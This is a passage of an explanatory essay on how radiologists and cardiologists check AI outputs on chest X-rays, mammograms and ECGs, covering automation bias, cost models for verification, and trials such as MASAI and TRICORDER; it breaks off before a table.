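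Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings into three groups by how this mistake should affect them. In 23% of readings, it should have moved the radiologist in the wrong direction, and with the list the gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard grew by 4.2 points. In 25%, it should have moved the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the gap shrank by 9.5 points. In the rest, the direction was right but the radiologist might overshoot, and the gap grew by 3.2 points. Averaged over all readings, these changes nearly cancel. Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered this part of the analysis, so it is less secure than the finding that the list brought no average gain.

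Any check in which a radiologist reads the image independently and compares answers with the algorithm risks counting the same evidence twice. If a rib shadow that resembles a nodule misleads them both, they will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each film for airspace opacity, the white patches that pneumonia and several other conditions cause. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the algorithm should decide nearly all films alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half of the films, mostly without seeing the list. On many of those films, a radiologist who correctly combined the list with their own reading would do better with it. The calculation considers one finding at a time and assumes radiologists would read as before even if they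 knew they were being sent the difficult films.

### When is checking worth the effort?

The experiment measured what happened when radiologists had the list in front of them. Huang and colleagues consider a clinician who can choose whether to use the tool at all, and how carefully to check it. Their model needs five quantities:

- p_w is the probability that the clinician is right when working alone.
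- p_a is the probability that the tool is right.
- φ (phi) is the detection rate, the share of the tool's errors that the clinician catches.
- C_w is the time or effort the clinician needs to make the diagnosis alone.
- C_v is the checking cost.

If the clinician checks the tool's output, and running the tool itself costs nothing, then:

probability of a correct result = p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ · p_w

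expected cost = C_v + (1 − p_a) · φ · C_w

The result is correct if the tool was right (probability p_a). It is also correct if the tool was wrong (1 − p_a), the clinician noticed (φ), and the clinician then made the right diagnosis (p_w). The clinician spends effort on checking every time, but on a full diagnosis only after catching an error.

C_v is much smaller than C_w for a ventricle outline, but close to it for a list of probabilities. If the two are equal, the tool saves no time, and it adds time whenever the clinician catches an error and has to do a second reading. It is then worth using only if the checked result is more accurate than the clinician's own.

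The clinician in the model has three options: make the diagnosis alone, accept the tool's output unchecked, or accept it after checking. Let B be what a correct result, as opposed to a wrong one, is worth to the clinician, in the same units as the costs. Checking is better than accepting the output unchecked when

(1 − p_a) · φ · (B · p_w − C_w) > C_v

The left side is the chance of catching an error multiplied by the value of redoing the diagnosis. It is small when the tool rarely errs or the clinician rarely notices its errors. A clinician who is bad at spotting the tool's errors therefore has little reason to look for them.

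Small differences between clinicians can lead to very different choices. In one of Huang and colleagues' illustrations, the clinician is right 75% of the time, the tool is right 65% of the time, and B is 14 units, so the clinician's extra accuracy is worth 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units. If two clinicians are too poor at checking to bother with it, one who needs 1.3 units of effort for a diagnosis will work alone and be right 75% of the time. One who is slightly slower and needs 1.5 units will accept whatever the tool produces and be right 65% of the time.

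The switch is abrupt because all cases in the model are alike, so the best option for one is the best for all. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the clinician hands over more of the work, some clinicians handed over only part of it and the change became gradual. Real films also vary in difficulty, so a hospital's radiologists might gradually come to accept the list, starting with the films that look easy.

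With the same numbers, a better tool can make results worse. If the tool's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the clinician's extra accuracy is worth only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 units. A poor checker who needs 1 unit of effort to make a diagnosis used to work alone and was right 75% of the time. That clinician now accepts the tool's output unchecked, because the extra accuracy is worth less than the effort, and the results are right 70% of the time. Patients do better than before only once the tool's accuracy passes 75%.

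This clinician is careful and judges the tool correctly, but has different incentives from the hospital, which usually loses more from a wrong diagnosis and bears only part of the burden of the clinician's effort. Training can backfire for the same reason. A clinician who gets slightly better at checking may switch from working alone to checking the tool's output, but still miss so many of its errors that they are less accurate than they were alone.

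### One radiologist, 38 films

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one of the 33 radiologists in Vietnam, using films read without the clinical history. They counted a film as correct only if the answers for all 14 findings matched the experts', which is why every score is low. On 38 films, the radiologist was right on 44.7% alone, the algorithm on 36.8%, and the radiologist with the algorithm's list on 39.5%. Putting these figures into the first formula gives the detection rate:

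φ = (0.395 − 0.368) / ((1 − 0.368) × 0.447) ≈ 0.09

So the radiologist caught about 9% of the algorithm's errors. They would have had to catch about 28% to be as accurate with the list as without it.

The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 films, so the detection rate depends on a single film. If the radiologist had been right on one more film with the list, the rate would have been 19%, and with one fewer it would have been zero.

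Working alone took the radiologist an average of 172.5 seconds per film. Huang and colleagues put the time with the list at 116.8 seconds, and the second formula then gives the checking cost:

C_v = 116.8 − (1 − 0.368) × 0.093 × 172.5 ≈ 106.7 seconds

On these figures, checking takes about 60% as long as reading the film alone. But the 116.8 seconds is an estimate, and the radiologist took longer with the list than without it. Huang and colleagues reasoned that some of the recorded time was spent entering answers, so they subtracted the full 172.5 seconds multiplied by the share of films on which the radiologist and the algorithm gave the same answers. That probably removes too much, since most of those 172.5 seconds were presumably spent reading the film. Without the subtraction, the checking time is more than 162 seconds, nearly as long as an unaided reading.

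Even with the lower estimate, this radiologist does best under the model by ignoring the list. Huang and colleagues assume that the radiologist puts the best possible amount of effort into checking, and from this they infer that a correct result is worth 4,646 seconds of work to the radiologist. The three options compare as follows, where the net value is the value of the correct results minus the time spent.

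| Option | Correct | Time per film | Net value per film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 44.7% | 172.5 seconds | 1,906 seconds |
| Accept unchecked | 36.8% | 0 seconds | 1,712 seconds |
| Accept after checking | 39.5% | 116.8 seconds | 1,717 seconds |

Checking is barely better than accepting the list unseen, and both are well behind working alone.

Huang and colleagues use the example to show how to derive the model's quantities from hospital data. They say that it doesn't validate the model or estimate AI's causal effects, and that it leaves out learning over time. The model also may not describe how the radiologists worked. It assumes that a clinician starts from the tool's answer and looks for mistakes, but the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated suggest that radiologists mostly formed their own view and then adjusted it a little.

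The model also leaves out correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overturns. Huang and colleagues excluded the 4.9% of cases in which the algorithm was right and the clinician appeared to have overridden it. In a set of 38 films that would be about two, enough to outweigh the one film the radiologist gained by checking. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the algorithm gave a probability below 0.2, it came closer to the specialists on its own than the radiologists did with its list, which suggests that such mistakes matter. If this radiologist had replaced one in ten of the algorithm's correct answers with a wrong one, accuracy would have fallen by 3.7 percentage points, more than the 2.6 points that checking added.

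## Screening mammograms: checking what was flagged and what was passed over

Screening programmes invite healthy women every year or two for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to find cancers before they cause symptoms. Software for reading mammograms usually gives each examination a risk score and marks suspicious spots. As with the boxes on chest X-rays, a radiologist can quickly dismiss a wrong mark, but can find an unmarked tumour only by searching both breasts, normally in two views each.

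### The cost of finding a miss

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software flags 500 women, including 54 of those with cancer, a sensitivity of 90%. About one flagged woman in nine has cancer. The other 9,500 examinations include six cancers, so a radiologist who overlooked nothing would have to read about 1,580 of them for each cancer found.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) assume in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a radiologist reads about 50 screening examinations an hour. At that pace, reading the flagged examinations takes ten hours, or 11 minutes per cancer, while reading the unflagged ones takes 190 hours, or nearly 32 hours per cancer.

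Rarity also makes each cancer harder to notice. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of normal images in a row expects the next one to be normal, and may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before calling a shadow suspicious. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that misses rise as prevalence falls. The software's sorting therefore makes its own misses harder to catch, because cancer is rarer among the women it doesn't flag. In the example, 0.6% of all the women have cancer, but only 0.06% of the unflagged ones do.

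### What readers do with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

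When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Someone picking at random from the five main categories would be right 20% of the time.

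The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI system, and a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer. The 80% includes any help from the correct suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

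Dratsch next planned to study radiologists' decisions with eye-tracking, according to RSNA (2023), the society that publishes the journal. A group at the University of Nottingham has since done so with a commercial product, in a pilot study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the software. The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

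False alarms did not cause the same harm. In another 14 cases, the software marked a healthy breast, but the readers' specificity still rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot when reading alone. When they used the software, it put three marks on the same image, with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, and only two readers marked anything. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

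Both changes could also mean that the readers had become less willing to call anything abnormal in the second round, for reasons unrelated to any particular mark. The eye-tracking slightly supports automation bias, because the readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second when the software had missed the cancer (0.44 against 0.47). But that difference is too small to explain the drop by itself. Some readers presumably looked at the tumour and took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

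Of these 60 cases, 40 had cancer, and the software had missed 14 of them. Screening clinics don't see that mix of cases, so the drop may be a different size there. It would probably still occur, since the result agrees with Dratsch's and this study used real software, unlike Dratsch's. In a separate study from Milan, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

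Drawing radiologists' attention to marked regions helps when the marks are right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the software, they spent more time looking at the regions it marked and less time on the rest of the breast, and they were better overall at distinguishing breasts with cancer from healthy ones.

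Radiologists who change their minds after seeing the software's output are not always trusting it blindly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some trainee radiologists who changed a category said that the software had pointed to something they had overlooked, while others said they had trusted it over their own judgment. Among those who changed only how confident they felt, trust was the main reason. This worries me less than if trust had changed the diagnosis, but the change in confidence could still make a radiologist less inclined to look again.

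### The Swedish trial

Computer-aided detection, which preceded the current software, also marked suspicious spots, but its benefits never justified its use in screening. Lång and colleagues write that it raised false alarms and costs. In one study, detection of in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) rose by 34% after its introduction, without a similar rise in invasive cancers, and the increase could have been due to chance.

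The largest test of the newer software is MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial that enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and half the women in the trial got this double reading. For the other half, the program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists would read it. The radiologists could see the score from the start. If the program had marked suspicious areas, they were supposed to display the marks only after reading the images without them, a mild form of cognitive forcing.

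Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the software group:

| Score | Radiologists | Marks available | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software gave its top score to 7% of the women, who had 85% of the cancers found. The radiologists recalled 416 of those 2,875 women for further tests, and half of the 416 had cancer. So they dismissed most of the software's high scores. They were instructed to recall women with the most suspicious 1% or so of examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but in the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

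Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, give the results for all the women:

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women that the software had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, but nobody timed the readings, and the true figure depends on how long the high-scoring examinations took to read.

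Radiologists achieved this gain without verifying every output. Most examinations had no marks to verify, and one radiologist read them instead of two. The second reading went to the small group where cancer was most likely, and the radiologists knew which group they were reading. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms where they knew cancer was rare and to miss less where they knew it was common. The design thus used the same prevalence effect that makes unflagged cancers hard to find.

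The trial tested the scores, the marks and the change in reading together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that combined software with a single radiologist's reading in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI did better partly because its radiologists had the software's information while they read, though the earlier studies also used different software.

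### The cancers that appeared later

Lång and colleagues took the steady number of false alarms as a sign that the software had caused no harmful automation bias. The false-alarm rate can reveal too much trust in high scores, but it won't rise if a radiologist misses a tumour because of a low score. That tumour may show up months later as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

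*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the double-reading group after two years of follow-up. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, but it did not establish a decrease.

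Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the total number of cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, was about 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. Women were randomly assigned to the groups, so both should have started with about the same number of tumours. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

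Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones. That is encouraging, but Sánchez notes that the trial's three reports include no measure of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

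Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of what radiologists overlooked. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20% to 30% of these cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the others may have grown since then or been invisible on the image, in which case more checking would not have caught them.

The radiologists in MASAI were mostly experienced, and all worked at one centre with one AI program and one make of mammography machine. A screening programme with less experienced radiologists might not be able to use a single reader for nine in ten examinations as safely.

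### Whether software should clear images alone

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination. The table above shows why some people want to let the software clear some examinations alone. If it had cleared all those with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about 30,000 of their 46,345 readings, and the programme would have missed six of 244 cancers. At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading for each of those six cancers. They also recalled women who reported a lump or another symptom, so finding a few of the six may not have depended on the image.

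*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that found a similar tradeoff between workload and missed cancers. Moshina and colleagues applied commercial software to 30,724 past examinations and estimated that it could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Because the study was retrospective, it couldn't show how radiologists would behave once the easier cases were removed.

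A prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested such a scheme in 31,301 women. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and the software cleared the rest. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of standard reading. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several angles.

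Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the earlier ones. A programme short of radiologists might accept more recalls in exchange for a smaller workload. The results don't show how many cancers were in the examinations that nobody read, because a detection rate counts only the cancers someone found. Hospitals could have radiologists read a sample of the cleared images, but cancers are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

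The negative predictive value, which supporters often cite, is the share of cleared women who are free of cancer. It can be high even when a programme misses many cancers. In the example of 10,000 women, a programme that cleared everyone without looking would be right 99.4% of the time. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a US study by Milch and colleagues in which software had a negative predictive value of 99.8% and radiologists 99.9%, but the software caught 74.4% of the cancers and the radiologists 88.6%.

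When the software in that study also flagged examinations of intermediate risk, it caught 94.0% of cancers but flagged 41.8% of all women. If radiologists read only those examinations, and their misses were unrelated to the software's, the two together would catch 0.94 × 0.886, or about 83% of cancers, somewhat less than the radiologists alone. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. Radiologists might also become more alert with fewer normal images to read, though Wolfe points out that removing half the examinations would raise the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%, which readers may not notice.

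Newer software may not be better at finding the cancers radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers that got the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers, which radiologists had passed, stayed at about 45%. This supports letting the newer version clear more images, since a radiologist would add less, but many of the cancers most in need of a second look still get lower scores.

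Gommers does not think MASAI justifies replacing radiologists, and stresses in ecancer's report that the trial's method still needs at least one radiologist to read each examination.

Software can also read after the radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study in Scotland, in which two people first read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. If they cleared a woman whom the software would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. Yao and Chae discuss a French study of the same approach, in which software rechecked mammograms that radiologists had classed as normal or benign. The software searches for missed cancers, and people then check only the regions it marks. Radiologists still have to read every examination first, so this approach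 does not relieve the shortage of radiologists that led programmes to consider the software.

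## Electrocardiograms: recordings too long to re-read and patterns no reader can see

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A cardiologist can check the rhythm that software names on a ten-second tracing by looking at the waves. When software searches two weeks of recording for brief disturbances, the cardiologist sees only the strips it picks out. Software can also predict from a normal-looking tracing that the heart pumps weakly, which a cardiologist cannot confirm or reject by looking at the tracing.

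### Ten seconds of visible waves

On an electrocardiogram, each normal heartbeat produces the same shapes: a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a tall spike called the QRS complex as the ventricles activate, and a T wave as the ventricles recover (Di Costanzo, Spaccarotella and colleagues, *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms*, 2024). In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that can lead to a stroke, the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. A cardiologist can check a label of "atrial fibrillation" in a few seconds by looking for P waves and comparing the gaps between spikes. If there is a steady row of P waves, each followed by a spike, the label is wrong.

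The cardiologist can also catch abnormalities the software missed, because a ten-second tracing contains only about a dozen heartbeats and fits on a page. The check is worth making because a patient wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation may receive blood thinners, which raise the risk of bleeding without any benefit.

Doctors can see the waves on a tracing and still misread them. Di Costanzo and colleagues describe a test by Zhu and colleagues on 828 ten-second tracings with 21 possible rhythms. The software got 80% right, while cardiologists got between 67% and 75%, depending on their experience. The cardiologists worked without the software's labels, so the test didn't measure how well they would have judged them. But if a cardiologist and the software disagree about a hard tracing, the cardiologist may well be the one who is wrong.

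*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* reports that another rhythm-labelling program made much the same mistakes as expert cardiologists. As with chest X-rays, a doctor who makes the same mistake as the program will agree with its label and miss the error.

### Two weeks of heartbeats

Some dangerous rhythms last less than a minute and occur once a week, so doctors ask patients to wear a recorder for days or weeks. A two-week recording at 70 beats a minute contains about 1.4 million heartbeats. It would fill about 121,000 ten-second tracings, and a doctor who glanced at each for one second would need nearly 34 hours.

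DeepRhythmAI, a program from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics, reduces a long recording to a few strips. It finds every spike in the recording and classifies each heartbeat by its shape and the rhythm around it. It then identifies rhythms from the sequence of heartbeats. Those that meet a set definition, such as atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds or a pause of at least 3.5 seconds, can go to a physician as short strips.

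A physician can confirm or dismiss a strip from a two-week recording as quickly as a ten-second tracing, because both provide the same kind of evidence. But the strip doesn't show the rest of the recording. If the software mistook a run of dangerous beats for electrical noise, the physician would have no reason to look at that part of the recording.

A technician usually reviews the software's findings before they reach the physician. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a screening trial, describes a typical arrangement. An algorithm searched the recordings from a wearable monitor, technicians at the monitoring company reviewed the candidate findings, and the researchers who received the reports did not re-read the tracings.

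In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen without the technicians. They ran DeepRhythmAI on recordings from 14,606 American patients, made for ordinary medical reasons between 2016 and 2019 and lasting 14 days on average. At the time, 167 certified technicians had reviewed these recordings with the help of older software.

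For the reference standard, seventeen panels of three experts, each panel including at least two cardiologists, labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat. The strips came from a random sample of episodes that the AI, the technicians or both had reported, and the panels did not know why any strip had been selected. Of these strips, 2,236 concerned serious arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms), including long pauses and sustained fast rhythms.

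| | AI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for serious arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed serious arrhythmias per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Share of reported serious arrhythmias that were real | 71.3% | 82.7% |

A miss here means that the AI or the technician overlooked every episode of that arrhythmia in the recording. The technicians' disadvantage grew with the length of the recording. They were about 8 times as likely as the AI to miss a serious arrhythmia in recordings of one or two days, and 18 times as likely in those of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest fatigue, information overload and the older software as causes, so the technicians might have done better with newer software.

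In 1,000 two-week recordings, the AI would raise about 170 false alarms and the technicians about 70. With the AI, physicians would therefore have about 100 more strips to dismiss, but about 40 fewer serious arrhythmias would be missed. The additional false alarms seem a small drawback by comparison, but they were unevenly spread across rhythms. Only 27% of the AI's reports of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, were correct, against 68% of the technicians'. A physician who has to dismiss nearly three-quarters of these strips may become too quick to dismiss the rest.

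The study could not count arrhythmias that both the AI and the technicians missed, because nobody sent those strips to a panel. If the AI's misses were unrelated to the technicians', both would have missed only about 0.3% of the serious arrhythmias. The true share is probably higher, because a faint episode in a noisy stretch is hard for both to detect. Johnson and colleagues point out that counting these shared misses would lower both sensitivities but leave the AI ahead.

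Removing the technicians would also remove the second reading that exposed the AI's misses in the study. A hospital could keep some of that protection if technicians or a different program analyzed a random sample of recordings and a cardiologist reviewed any disagreements with the AI.

### A weak heart behind a normal tracing

Rhythm-labelling software learns mostly from tracings that people have labelled, so another person can look at the same waves and judge the label. Software that predicts a weak heart learns from the ECGs of patients who also had a heart ultrasound, with the ejection fraction from the ultrasound as the correct answer. Its developers adjust a neural network to reduce the difference between its predictions and the ultrasound results. After training on many thousands of tracings, the network can predict the ultrasound result for a patient who has had only an ECG.

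No one needs to know at any stage which feature of the tracing matters. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that the developers of EchoNext, which looks for several kinds of structural heart disease, used more than a million ECG–ultrasound pairs from over 230,000 patients. No cardiologist has learned to read ECGs that way. Di Costanzo and colleagues note that conventional ECG reading is poor at revealing a weak left ventricle.

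*Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* reports that an early Mayo Clinic model, published in 2019 by Attia and colleagues, detected a low ejection fraction with 86.3% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity on more than 50,000 ECGs. So when such a model predicts a low ejection fraction and a cardiologist finds the tracing normal, the cardiologist's opinion is little evidence against the prediction, because a cardiologist would also find the tracing normal in most cases where the model correctly detects the condition from a normal-looking ECG.

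Knowing which part of the recording influenced the software's prediction doesn't help much either. Di Costanzo and colleagues report that the stretch between the T wave and the next P wave strongly influenced predictions of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A cardiologist can look at that stretch but has no rule for how a narrowed valve should change it.

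The doctor can still reject a prediction for other reasons. The patient may have had a normal ultrasound last week, or the tracing may be one the software was not designed for. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of one FDA-cleared program at four American health systems. Of 16,000 ECGs, 2,040 did not meet the program's input requirements, and the test excluded patients whose pacemakers were driving their heartbeats. A doctor can check for a pacemaker in seconds, but that only shows whether the software should have made a prediction.

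Software also finds such patterns in medical images. It can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot reliably do. It can also predict a defect in DNA repair from an ordinary stained slide of a bowel tumour, whereas pathologists normally need a separate laboratory test to establish it.

### Ultrasound as the check

Doctors can't confirm a predicted weak heart by looking at the tracing, so they need another test, usually an ultrasound to measure the ejection fraction. Because this test takes equipment, a trained operator and an appointment, doctors order it mainly for patients the software flags. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* describes an American primary-care trial in which only a positive result triggered an alert and advice to consider an ultrasound.

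Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested this kind of alert at a hospital in Taiwan. They randomly assigned 13,631 inpatients, none under a cardiologist's care, to two groups. Software screened both groups' ECGs for an ejection fraction of 50% or less, but doctors saw alerts only for the first group.

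| | Doctors saw alerts | Doctors saw no alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,840 | 6,791 |
| Flagged by the software | 629 | 583 |
| Flagged and given an ultrasound | 231 | 248 |
| Low ejection fraction confirmed | 79 | 50 |

Doctors who saw alerts ordered slightly fewer ultrasounds for flagged patients than doctors who did not, but found more weak hearts. They also consulted a cardiologist about flagged patients more often, in 29.3% of cases against 23.5%. The cardiologists may have been better at choosing whom to scan. If so, they contributed knowledge of the patient, since they could not have judged the prediction from the tracing. This is only a plausible explanation, because Tsai and colleagues had not planned the analysis of consultations.

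Among the patients who had an ultrasound after an alert, about two in three did not have a low ejection fraction. But 398 of the 629 flagged patients had no ultrasound within the month, so nobody learned in that time whether their alerts were correct. Bollmann and colleagues report that roughly half of flagged patients received no work-up in both this trial and the American one. Some doctors presumably had good reasons, such as a patient too ill to benefit. Others may have overruled a prediction they had no way to judge.

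Patients whom the software did not flag were checked even less. Judging by the published percentages, about 15% of them had an ultrasound, ordered for other reasons, and these scans found roughly two dozen weak hearts. In an earlier validation, the software had missed more than a quarter of patients with a low ejection fraction, so the 85% who weren't scanned probably included more.

Even so, the alerts helped find disease. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the Taiwanese and American trials with one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Screening found 36% more cases of low ejection fraction, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. In the two trials where doctors decided whom to scan, the number of ultrasounds hardly changed. The paper rates the certainty of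 this evidence as high in its text but low in its table, which makes it less clear how far to trust the pooled result. Bollmann and colleagues add that neither the Taiwanese nor the American trial was designed to show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

A normal ultrasound doesn't always prove the software wrong. In Attia's study, patients with a positive ECG prediction and a normal ultrasound were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those with a negative prediction. Some apparent false alarms were therefore early warnings. The doctor can't tell which ones, and has to decide whether to repeat the ultrasound in a year for a patient who has no measurable heart problem now.

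### The TRICORDER trial

A confirmatory test matters only if doctors use the tool. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a device that a general practitioner (GP) holds against the patient's chest. It records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple ECG. Three algorithms then give a yes or no for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

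Kelshiker and colleagues randomly assigned 205 British general practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients, to receive the devices and training or to carry on as usual. The main outcome was the number of new heart failure diagnoses in the patients' records. After 12 months, the rate in the practices with the devices was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with a range of uncertainty from 0.86 to 1.02. The trial found no benefit and nearly ruled out even a small increase in diagnoses.

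That comparison includes every registered patient, though doctors used the device on few of them. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 patients, fewer than two for every 100. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently by the end of the year. Kelshiker told Imperial College that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with the practices' electronic records, according to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

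The results look much better for the patients whom doctors did examine with it. Compared with similar patients in the other practices, they were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely with valve disease. News reports in 2025 led with these figures, months before the full paper appeared.

In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why these results are weaker evidence. The trial randomized practices, but doctors chose whom to examine, and they are more likely to use a heart device on a patient who seems to have a heart problem. The researchers matched the examined patients to similar ones elsewhere, but could link the records of only about half of those examined. The commenter Florian Klinglmueller adds that the examined patients were older and more often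 had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching may not have fully removed these differences. The device may well help when doctors use it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The confirmatory tests also took work. Patients whom the device flagged for heart failure then had a heart scan and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. The British Heart Foundation reports that two-thirds of them did not have the disease. Negative results may be a bigger concern, since these patients had come to the doctor with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs. Klinglmueller reads the trial's secondary analyses as showing a sensitivity of only 20% to 40%, but could not find how the researchers had established who was ill. If the figure is right, the device missed most patients with disease, and a doctor who was reassured by a negative result might have skipped the blood test.

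### Extra ultrasounds for each extra case

*Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026), a smaller American study, compared an AI stethoscope with ordinary listening in the same 357 patients, all aged 50 or over and at risk of heart disease. Sensitivity was 92.3% for the AI and 46.2% for the primary care doctors and other clinicians. Specificity was 86.9% for the AI and 95.6% for the clinicians. The European Society of Cardiology (2026), whose journal published the study, says that flagged patients would then have an ultrasound. It also reports the researchers' view that earlier detection balances the extra false alarms.

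Whether it does depends partly on how common the disease is. Suppose that 3% of patients have moderate or severe valve disease, slightly less than in the study. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* gives a similar figure, 3.1%, for a narrowed aortic valve alone among Americans aged 65 to 85. If everyone with a positive result has an ultrasound, 1,000 patients would fare as follows:

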